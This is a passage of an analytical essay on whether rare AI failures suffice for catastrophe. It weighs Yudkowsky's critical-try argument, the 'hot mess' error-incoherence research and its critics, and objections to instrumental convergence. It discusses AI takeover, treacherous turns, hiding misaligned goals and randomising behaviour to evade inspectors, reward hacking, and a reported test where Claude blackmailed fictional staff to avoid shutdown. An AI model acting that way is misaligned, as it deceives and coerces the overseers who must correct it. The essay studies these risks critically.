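Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. One of his two spacecraft examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982, engineers sent it new software to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact. They had made the software replaceable so that they could fix errors, but this error cut the link they needed to send a replacement.

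This is a problem for any calculation with a fixed r. Suppose each of the 1,000 failures in the earlier example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently disabling the recovery system. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent, and if one does, people will not recover from any later failure. A recovery rate of 0.99999, measured while the system was working, would not reflect this risk.

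NASA lost contact with the other spacecraft, the Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during 11 months of weightless flight, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on the ground could not reproduce those conditions exactly. Yudkowsky expects the difference between safe tests and real use to be far greater for superintelligence, partly because a capable AI can work out whether it would win. He compares such tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

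A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay restates the problem as one of two speeds, saying that people lose control when a system goes off course faster than they can correct it. Viking 1 lost its means of correction, and nobody could see that the Mars Observer needed correcting. The commenter treats Yudkowsky's third example, the fall of France in 1940, as a case of misjudging both speeds. According to Yudkowsky, the French command thought a German army would need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest, leaving plenty of time to move troops there.

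Experience with weaker AI systems may still be useful, and Yudkowsky denies having claimed otherwise. Christiano had accused him of often blurring two claims, that people must get the first critical try right and that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the question was always whether people can learn enough. Another commenter accepts that there will be critical tries, but expects preparation with weaker systems to reduce the chance of catastrophe substantially. That preparation could include studying how the weaker systems misbehave, strengthening the world's defences and using AI to do safety research. The disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Stories about spacecraft cannot settle it, because they show that careful engineers sometimes fail on the first real attempt, but not how often AI developers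 would.

There may also be several critical tries, since people who survive the first could go on to build a more powerful AI. A commenter points out that if the tries never end, catastrophe may eventually become almost certain even if the risk falls each time. Suppose the tries are independent and the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 on the first, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The chance of surviving 99 tries is then 1 in 100, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving 99 tries is 50.5 per cent, and it never falls below 50 per cent. The difference is that the risks in the second series add up to a finite total. But the commenter who puts more faith in preparation expects only a limited number of rounds, ending either in catastrophe or in a handover to AI systems that can manage the problem properly.

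### From a failure to a catastrophe

The formula counts unrecovered failures, and most of these would be far too small to be catastrophes. If only one in a million were large enough, the 63 per cent in the table would fall to about one in a million. Another way to correct for this is to count only the opportunities on which a catastrophe is possible, so that a billion conversations about recipes would add nothing to N. If, as Carlsmith hopes, no single AI could ever take over, N would be zero for takeovers by a single system, but not for joint failures.

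A takeover also requires many competent steps. If it took 20 particular actions in order, and an AI with no aim happened to take the right one a tenth of the time, the AI would complete the sequence once in 10^20 attempts. Even over a billion attempts, the chance that random slips would produce a takeover would be about 1 in 100 billion.

However, a goal could connect the steps without being present in every run. Suppose that once in a million runs an AI adopts a harmful goal and pursues it competently until the run ends. Hardly anyone would call its misbehaviour consistent. The reply to the sceptics therefore succeeds against the idea that an AI must misbehave consistently across runs, though a takeover by one AI would still require consistency within a run.

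One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thinks the whole dispute depends on how alignment fails. If the failure produces an AI that hides its aims in order to seize power, people get only one chance. If it produces an AI that cheats to earn good ratings or behaves erratically in unfamiliar situations, the commenter does not consider it a threat to humanity's survival. That probably dismisses the second kind of failure too quickly, because systems without any long-term aim could take part in the kind of cascade that Christiano describes. But a cascade could be catastrophic only if people already depended on AI so heavily that they could not manage while it was down. Likewise, a single slip could do enough damage only if somebody had connected the AI to something that would turn the slip into a catastrophe, such as an automatic system for launching nuclear weapons.

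The AI may also have only one chance. One commenter asked why, if first attempts at difficult things tend to fail, an AI's first takeover attempt wouldn't fail too. Another compared this to war, where each side gets one try and the side that makes fewer serious mistakes wins. He also doubted that defeating one attempt would lead people to prevent all later ones. A failed attempt might give people a valuable warning, so p and r could both improve, but only if people act on it.

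The argument that rare failures are enough proves little without estimates of p and r, because it applies whether catastrophe is nearly certain or very unlikely. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare objects that its thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The first question is largely about p and the second about r, while the third affects how much people can improve either in time.

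Measuring r would be especially difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one failure in 100,000 goes unrecovered, people would need to observe about 300,000 independent failures and recover from every one. Those failures would also have to resemble the dangerous ones, but people can safely collect such a record only from failures too mild to cause a catastrophe.

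## The view that AI will fail inconsistently, as in industrial accidents

Some researchers expect very capable AI systems to fail much as people and factories do, through confusion and lapses that serve no goal. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made this case in his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He argued that the paperclip story assumes "supercoherence", meaning that a superintelligent machine would pursue one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does.

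He hypothesised that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, he pointed out, yet they change their aims and sabotage their own plans. When language models do something unexpected, their behaviour is poorly thought out and can change with the wording of the prompt or the random numbers used to generate the answer. They are almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own instead of following their instructions. Acting only in pursuit of one goal is also a severe constraint on a system, and he expected it to become harder to meet as systems grow more complex.

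### A survey of hot messes

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 people he knew, all with a PhD or working towards one. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked all the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked the second group to judge how well the pursuit of a single fixed goal would explain each entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess". He shuffled the lists and didn't tell the participants his hypothesis.

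The participants tended to judge creatures, organisations and machine-learning models as less coherent the more intelligent they thought them. They considered the models far less coherent than living things of the same intelligence. They largely agreed about which entities were intelligent but often disagreed widely about which were coherent, so Sohl-Dickstein suspects they understood the question in different ways. They may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. A crow, for example, could be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people cannot interpret.

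The question probably conflates having simple goals with pursuing goals well. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong critique of later work by Sohl-Dickstein and others, notes that a thermostat can beat Google on such a ranking because it has one simple goal. Google has many goals, but that doesn't mean it pursues them badly. Someone who keeps making and breaking the same resolution is incoherent in a more damaging way, because making it and breaking it defeat each other.

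Sohl-Dickstein also accepts that an agent could become more effective while becoming less coherent. He treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. If an AI's capability grew tenfold while that share fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the AI would be five times as effective. So even if smarter systems were shown to be less coherent, they might not be less dangerous.

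He does see one advantage in messy failures, that people are unlikely to miss them. A coherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until its interests and ours diverged, but an incoherent one would show its faults at every stage of development. He compares the resulting risks to industrial accidents and misinformation. He also suggests that people should worry more about the kind of failure in the paperclip story if intelligence and coherence started to rise together.

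### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The survey recorded what a few people believed about AI systems. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how such systems actually fail. The researchers gave models the same tasks repeatedly and compared their mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein was on the team, which did the work in summer 2025 through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

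They used a standard statistical method that splits error into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. With squared distances, the two add up to the total:

Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance / error

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A scale that reads 2 kg too high half the time and 2 kg too low the other half has the same squared error, but it is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

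The same calculation works for multiple-choice questions. Suppose A is the right answer, and a model picks A in 70 per cent of runs and B in the other 30. An option scores 1 when the model picks it and 0 otherwise. On average A scores 0.7 when it should score 1, and B scores 0.3 when it should score 0, so bias² is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A wrong run is off by 1 on both options, so its squared error is 2. Since 30 per cent of runs are wrong, the total error averages 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Variance makes up the remaining 0.42, so error-incoherence is 0.42/0.6, or 70 per cent. A model that picked B every time would have an error-incoherence of zero.

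The team mostly reported a version that uses logarithms instead of squared distances, and found the same overall pattern with both. Both versions measure how consistent the final results are across runs, but don't take into account whether the steps within a run served a common aim.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all of which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They were all available by mid-2025, so the results describe systems that are now more than a year old. Someone would have to repeat the measurements on newer models to know whether the pattern has lasted.

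Two of the tests, GPQA and MMLU, are multiple-choice. GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MMLU covers many subjects. The team collected 30 answers to each question, three from each of ten prompts that opened with different worked examples. They asked the commercial models for a probability for each option, so that the answers could reflect uncertainty instead of being guesses.

In SWE-bench Verified, a model fixes faults in real software. The team ran each of the 500 tasks 30 times and used the task's automatic tests. A test that the model's code passed in half of its attempts contributed equally to bias² and variance, while a test that it failed every time contributed only to bias.

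In the last set of questions, Hägele and colleagues asked models about topics such as survival and changes to their goals, and measured error against the answer labelled as safe. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between its two options almost every time. The team chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set.

Longer reasoning went with less consistent errors. The more a model wrote or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held for every task and model tested.

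A commenter on the critique called this obvious. The commenter argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, and nobody expects them to become more malicious there, so mistakes account for more of the error. This could explain differences between easy and hard questions, but the team also compared runs on the same question. They split the runs on each GPQA question and each SWE-bench task into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

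This still doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency, since a model may write at length because a run has already gone wrong. When the team used the setting that allows a model more reasoning, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So the amount of reasoning seems to matter less than whatever makes a model reason for unusually long on a particular attempt.

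Combining answers had a much stronger effect. The team took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If a model's error were half bias² and half variance, averaging 32 answers would cut its error-incoherence from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent.

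The averaged system would be more accurate, and nearly all of its remaining failures would be the same mistake repeated. Companies want reliable products, so they have good reason to remove random errors with methods like this one. The more of these errors they remove, the more consistent the remaining failures will be.

### Larger models

The evidence on whether larger models make more consistent errors is mixed. With Qwen3, the team sorted the MMLU questions by how long one of the larger versions reasoned about them. Bigger versions made more consistent errors on the quick questions but less consistent errors on those that needed the most reasoning. The team also found that errors became less consistent with size on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3, but not for Meta's Llama 3 on MMLU. Reasoning length predicted how inconsistent the errors were much better than model size did.

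A rise in error-incoherence can also accompany an improvement in every other respect, as two invented models show.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 33 per cent |
| Larger model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 67 per cent |

The larger model has less bias and less variance, and its error-incoherence doubles only because bias falls faster. Qwen3 improved in this way on the hardest questions.

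The critic accuses the team of emphasising the results that suited them. Gemma 3's errors became more consistent with size in four of the five groups of questions and only slightly less consistent in the hardest group, and the critic thinks Qwen3's upward slopes in error-incoherence look like noise. One of the researchers answered that two of the three settings show a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But one of those two is Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which the paper reports again, and the other is an experiment with very small models. The mixed results from real language models should count most, and the team now describes the relationship as inconsistent in its summary.

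That experiment tested whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue a goal reliably. The team wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, then trained small networks to imitate its steps. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than any commercial language model. Each network then had to search for the lowest point on its own from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which the team took to mean that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

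The critic objects that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability and got stuck on the way down, not because they were aiming at another place. A commenter replied that the result is still some evidence that models learn the right target first, and that the open question is how strong that evidence is. The evidence seems weak, because every training example came from a program heading for the correct point. In the boat-racing game described earlier, training went wrong because it rewarded something the designers didn't want, and nothing in the valley experiment corresponds to that.

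Hägele and colleagues recognise the gap. They distinguish between bias that arises when a model fails to do what training rewarded and bias that arises when training rewards the wrong thing. They believe their own tasks contained little of the second kind. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that this bias will come to dominate as models improve, because better models make fewer errors of every other type. An extremely capable system would then steadily pursue a badly chosen goal, as in Bostrom's original story about a mistake in the goal system. They therefore want more research on badly specified goals and on "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

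### One takeover in a thousand runs

None of these experiments contained the most important case for deciding whether rare failures are enough. Suppose a model does its job properly in 999 runs out of 1,000, whatever the task, and carries out a competent takeover in the other. Score a proper run as 0 and a takeover as 1, and let p be the chance of a takeover.

| Quantity | Formula | Value when p = 0.001 |
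|---|---|---|
| Total error | p | 0.001 |
| Bias² | p² | 0.000001 |
| Variance | p(1 − p) | 0.000999 |
| Error-incoherence | 1 − p | 99.9 per cent |

By this measure the model is almost perfectly incoherent, even though every step of its one harmful run was part of the same plan. Another model that ruins its task once in 1,000 runs because it loses track of it would have the same figures.

Recording what happened in more detail hardly helps, because the rarity of the failures alone pushes the measure towards its maximum. On a question with three wrong options, a model that fails once in 1,000 runs and always picks the same wrong one has an error-incoherence of 99.9 per cent. If it spreads its failures evenly over all three, the figure is 99.93 per cent. The logarithmic version is even closer to 100 per cent in both cases.

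A sample of 30 runs has only about a 3 per cent chance of including such a failure anyway. The team tested whether 30 answers were enough by taking 100 from o3-mini, and found that the averages over all questions had settled by about 30. They noted that this may not hold for individual questions, where further sampling keeps turning up rarer answers.

Triggered misbehaviour can look random too. A model might fail whenever the prompt contains one worked example, and never otherwise. If that example appears in one of the ten prompts for a question, the model fails in three runs out of 30, and its error-incoherence is 90 per cent. Yet anyone who knew the trigger could predict every failure. If the researchers analysed the three runs with that prompt separately, they would find an error-incoherence of zero in those runs and no errors in the other 27.

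The measure works well when the trigger is part of the question, because the model then gives the same wrong answer in every run and all of the error is bias. But the test has to include that question. To distinguish a rare random failure from a rare purposeful one, researchers would need to guess which conditions might trigger it, sample those conditions heavily and examine what the model did during the run. An average over ordinary tasks can't distinguish the two, however many runs it includes.

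### What the results imply about capable AI

The critique also makes a simpler, equally strong objection, which is that the share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't measure how often the model fails or how much harm its failures do. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, nearly all of its error is variance, but the critic asks why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue harmful goals. At the other extreme, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

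One of the researchers accepted the point about the broken program but still preferred the model with mostly random error. The researcher argued that if this model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would vary between copies and over time.

The argument about copies has some value, because copies that go wrong in different ways would struggle to carry out a takeover that needed many of them to act together. People would also be less likely to face many identical failures at once. However, Hägele and colleagues also cite research finding that larger models tend to make the same errors as one another, even when different companies built them. Models can therefore vary randomly between runs and still share weaknesses.

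The measurements do not fully support the argument about time. The experiments compared the outcomes of many runs and did not measure consistency within a run, which a takeover by one AI requires. Runs with different outcomes may each have followed a steady plan.

The two sides also disagree about deception. The critic says the paper "basically assumes away" AI systems that behave well in order to gain power later. The researcher replied that such a system would appear as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That would be right if the tests observed the system bringing about that outcome, but a system preparing a treacherous turn would try to give the intended answer on every test. Its remaining errors would be unintentional, and perhaps mostly random. The critic describes such systems as looking incoherent but friendly for as long as people are measuring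 them.

Purposeful behaviour can even require randomness. A commenter gives the example of games in which the best strategy is to vary one's moves unpredictably. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player chooses each option a third of the time, and someone who compared the moves across games might see only noise. This makes little difference to GPQA, where each question has one right answer, but it would matter for an AI trying to evade inspectors. The simulated organisms in Ofria's experiment survived his test by performing the revealing tasks only some of the time.

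Another commenter defends the relevance of the results. Yudkowsky and others who share his view expect a capable AI to become generally good at achieving things before training has fixed what it should achieve. Such an AI would usually know the best way to get what it wanted and would take it every time. Its failures should therefore be consistent, like those of an agent in a platform game that learned to move right when its designers wanted it to collect a coin. Low bias and high variance in capable models would be some evidence against this view.

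The commenter also considers an AI that picks up a different goal in each run and pursues it competently. That combination looks unstable, because a system that retains so little about its goal that the goal changes between runs will probably also lose track of it from one day to the next and end up acting incoherently. This makes a rare purposeful run less likely, but still possible. A goal that came from the prompt could last as long as the prompt stayed in the model's context, then disappear when a new run began.

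The strength of this evidence depends on how a badly aligned system would behave under test. Suppose that models which are merely error-prone always show high variance. If half of all capable systems with wrong goals would hide those goals and also show high variance, then observing high variance halves the odds that a system has a wrong goal. If all of them would do both, observing it changes nothing. The commenter who argued that the findings are relevant seems to have had a modest shift in mind, calling them "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming.

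### Why anyone would expect incoherence to last

Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect future systems to fail inconsistently too. A language model is a dynamical system, so each step it takes depends on the state that earlier steps produced. Only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems steadily optimise one fixed goal. The team concludes that an AI is unlikely to become such an optimiser without considerable effort.

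According to the critique, systems able to write grammatical English are a vanishingly small fraction as well, and language models manage it because companies train them to. The researcher who replied agreed and said this was the point, because almost every interesting property takes hard work. If so, the argument gives no reason to expect steady pursuit of a goal to be harder to produce than anything else companies work hard on, and they are working hard on systems that can carry out long and difficult projects.

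They replied that AI companies try to reduce the total number of errors and pay no attention to how the remaining ones divide between bias and variance. Better models will come closer to doing what training rewarded, and the dispute is about what their remaining failures will look like. This is a fair description of the question, but it means that a general trend towards more capable agents cannot settle it for either side.

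This dispute stems from a disagreement about what counts as good evidence. The researcher points out that trends measured in small models have often held in much larger ones, and trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence. The critic thinks the team is extrapolating twice, from small models to superintelligent ones and then from patterns of error to what goes on inside a mind. The trends that held in the past mostly concerned how a model's total error falls with size. The team's results on how the composition of that error changes with size are inconsistent, so there is not yet a steady trend to extrapolate.

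### The narrower claim

After the critique appeared, one of the researchers wrote that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. The researcher noted that "coherence" could also mean how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run go together. Both are relevant to alignment, but the paper studied neither. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply about superintelligence.

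The team then revised the paper and its accompanying blog post. They changed "incoherence" to "error incoherence" in many places, though the abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference page for *The Hot Mess of AI* keeps the older wording. In the blog post, they narrowed a heading from the claim that scale does not imply "supercoherence" to the claim that scale does not make errors more coherent. They now describe the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, rather than "evidence". They also added a warning that their method needs tasks with clearly defined right answers, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

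The revision changed the paper's vocabulary more than its main conclusion. The revised abstract still suggests a future in which AI systems sometimes cause industrial accidents but are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". The experiments support the narrower claim that when reasoning models from 2025 failed at long tasks with known answers, they tended to fail differently each time.

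The revision also removed a passage from the blog post's list of implications. The passage, as quoted in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, warned that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI" and that industrial accidents can do serious harm. Both versions of the post illustrate the idea with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

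The example shows why random failures can matter as much as purposeful ones when nobody can repair the damage. Averaging 32 answers works for an exam question because the model can start again from the same point each time, but an AI that controls a reactor cannot start again once the core has melted. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it, and that correction may be impossible or impractical in the real world because actions are often irreversible.

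If the hot-mess view is right, failures of this type should occur on harmless occasions as well as dangerous ones, and the arithmetic for random slips would apply. People would then have many small accidents to learn from before a large one. But they would have no reason to expect that a large one will never come, and how bad it is would depend on what they have let the AI control.

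## Objections to the scenario's premises and framing

The hot-mess view is a forecast about how capable AI will fail. Other critics dispute the standard argument, either because they reject one of its premises or because they object to using the paperclip story to illustrate the danger. Not all of these objections are relevant to the claim that rare, unrecovered failures are enough for catastrophe.

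### Goals without maximising

Companies want AI systems that can work out how to achieve an objective, which is one reason to expect goal-directed AI. But Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk) that this may not be the kind of goal-directedness that makes the paperclip maximiser dangerous. A maximiser has a reason to control anything that could affect its goal, so it can clash with others whose aims look compatible with its own. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy to finish both projects, the two become rivals.

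A system can also push towards an outcome without taking every chance to bring it about. Grace calls such systems "pseudo-agents". Strictly speaking, every real goal-directed system is one, because no machine could do all the computation that perfect maximising requires. But pseudo-agents differ greatly in how many such chances they take. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by switching the heating on and off, and a cleverer one might also open the windows. A far more extreme machine would keep the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

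Grace thinks many useful systems could stay much closer to thermostats than to maximisers. She imagines a housekeeping robot that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It would tidy the house reliably, but it wouldn't look for new ways to get houses tidied, and nothing in it would push it to become more of a maximiser. A more sophisticated AI might make strategic plans for Walmart and forecast its sales without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that pattern of behaviour.

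Some people expect such systems to become maximisers anyway, because an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Grace replies that an attempted repair can leave the agent's preferences as inconsistent as before. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value those two equally. It now prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but nobody has measured how strong the pressure towards consistency is or how much consistency a disaster would require.

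Buyers also have reasons to avoid maximisers. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal does terrible damage, a system somewhat like one should do lesser damage that its owner would notice. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and Grace expects AI buyers to feel the same.

But an AI may be dangerous even if it falls well short of maximising. Grace herself says that humans may not be far along the spectrum and are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. Carlsmith's version of the standard argument requires only a planner, not a maximiser. The housekeeping robot is safe because it cannot find new ways to reach its goal, but a company that wants AI to do research or run a business is paying for that ability.

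Grace's objection barely weakens the argument from rare failures. A robot that follows fixed rules can meet a situation that the rules don't fit, and if it is running a chemical plant, the harm may be permanent. Market pressure is also weakest against this kind of failure, because customers avoid side effects they have seen and can't see a failure that hasn't happened yet. Grace adds that some of the harm falls on other people, so buyers will probably accept more goal-directedness than is good for society. If she is right, one type of rare failure does become less likely, where an AI carries out a long harmful plan in a single run. A weak pseudo-agent would be unlikely to make such a plan or keep to it.

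### Would most goals favour seeking power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants far more to the standard argument. He assumes that a superintelligence acts rationally on desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether its choices would lean towards survival, resources and the other aims on Bostrom's list.

Like Carlsmith, he distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines the two. For example, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk. The reply that a superintelligence could get resources at little cost already assumes something about its desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't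 want.

In the formal part of the paper, an agent's desires are a list of numbers, one for each way the world could turn out. A better outcome by the agent's own lights gets a higher number. Random desires meet three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every outcome.
- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that shared value as the same amount below it.
- Knowing the numbers for some outcomes tells you nothing about the others.

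Gallow proves from these conditions that, for any two actions, random desires are as likely to favour the first as the second, even if one action is seizing the power grid and the other is doing nothing. Any set of desires can be reflected about the shared value, so that an outcome five points above it moves to five points below. The reflected desires are exactly as likely as the originals, and they reverse the agent's preference between the two actions. The possible desires therefore form pairs, with one member of each pair favouring each action.

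When the agent has three or more actions to choose from, the odds can be uneven. It rates each action by averaging over the possible outcomes, which pulls the rating towards the middle. An action with a more predictable result is therefore more likely to be rated best, and also more likely to be rated worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent has about a 38 per cent chance of choosing the most predictable of three actions and a 29 per cent chance of choosing the least predictable. He also finds biases towards keeping the agent's present desires and towards actions that leave it more choices later.

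Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Improving its own mind might even leave more to chance, since the agent cannot foresee what it would choose afterwards. AI Frontiers adds that an AI may decline to build a more powerful version of itself because the new system might not share its goals, which is the same worry people have about AI. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards keeping the same desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but does not make catastrophe the default outcome.

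A commenter on a draft of the paper objected to the third condition, arguing that agents tend to value similar outcomes similarly. A paperclip maximiser, for example, must rate a world with a million and one clips slightly above a world with a million, and drawing every number independently would almost never produce such an agent. Gallow replied that he had picked the most natural distribution he could think of, and that critics who call power-seeking likely should specify which distribution they mean. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't settle whether his own distribution resembles anything that training would produce.

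Another commenter argued that the even odds mean less when the options are long plans instead of single actions. Suppose an agent has ten plans, each certain to lead to a different outcome, and nine of them begin with acquiring money. Random desires favour each plan equally often, so the agent starts by acquiring money nine times out of ten. Gallow himself found a similar bias towards keeping choices open. He denies that it amounts to a bias towards power, though he accepts that the two may coincide in particular decisions.

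In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But people often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing something about what the agent wants. A politician choosing between a fortune and a seat in the cabinet might find either more useful, depending on her aims, while complete control of the country would be more useful than both for almost any purpose. Tarsney therefore finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The classic argument is about such agents because, as Carlsmith explained, it assumes an AI that could take over very easily.

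Gallow's results are about deliberate choices, so they don't apply to random slips. They also don't rule out rare takeovers, because the claim that catastrophe is not the default is about most desires, and a rare takeover requires only a few systems with the wrong ones. Gallow proves that when an agent chooses among n actions, each with its own possible outcomes, random desires favour any given action with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). If one of ten available actions were a takeover, at least one random set of desires in 512 would favour it. This is not a forecast, because nobody trains AI by drawing desires at random, but one in 512 would be far too many if a single takeover were enough for catastrophe.

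### From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds another gap in the argument. Even if many agents would pursue power, they might not pursue enough of it to cause a catastrophe. He gives names to three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
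- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Like Carlsmith's employee who could hack her company, Thorstad would find the money useful. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money or influence, yet very few want permanent control over humanity, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed. Evidence for Goal Realization is therefore far from enough to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim the standard argument relies on.

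The usual argument for filling the gap is that people will build misaligned AI. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that, by its own values, the gains would outweigh the harm. He agrees that training can go wrong. One program, which lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. But that program was very simple, and he thinks language models understand people too well to make mistakes large enough to cause a catastrophe.

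For example, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give tumours to every living person to speed up its research. Its reply was a refusal, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

The model's answer is weak evidence because, although it shows that GPT-4o knew which answer was right, a capable AI would know that whatever its goal, according to the standard argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a more worrying test in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). When researchers told Claude it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, even though it could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

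Other researchers have tried to prove convergence mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which works by counting possible goals. In a much simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states, A and B, and it will stay in whichever state it values most. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B. Shutdown has the highest value in two of them, and A or B has the highest value in the other four, so most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

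Thorstad first objects that this is the wrong conclusion, because an AI that already wanted to disempower humanity would have a reason to resist shutdown, but resisting shutdown doesn't show that an AI wants to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that their agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad finds little argument for that step. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, so an AI that wanted only to save the whales would also seek power.

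He then proposes a cure, called Dreamland, for the problem they describe. Designers replace the single shutdown state with many harmless ones, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. With four dream states and the same two-state room, the highest of the six values falls in Dreamland in two-thirds of the possible orders, so most goals now favour going there. If counting goals is a good guide to what an AI will do, engineers have an easy way to make it harmless. If a sensible agent would instead see that dreaming is much the same as being switched off, counting goals is a poor guide, and the original result loses its force as well.

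Thorstad also questions why the count should matter. An agent acts on the values it has, so other possible orderings of its values are evidence about risk only if training could easily have produced them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding enough blackmail, murder and other crimes to his options would make nearly every reordering of his values favour a crime, but he would be hardly any likelier to commit one. This objection seems right, and it means evidence about possible danger has to come from how people train AI, not from counting goals.

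Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also doubt that instrumental convergence would lead an AI to cause human extinction. A state that seeks power does not necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about people in other countries. But modest concern may not restrain an agent that has a great deal to gain. In the earlier shutdown example, a fixed penalty for side effects kept the agent cautious when it stood to gain a billion clips, but had very little effect when it stood to gain a trillion. An AI could also take permanent control and leave everyone alive, which would still be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

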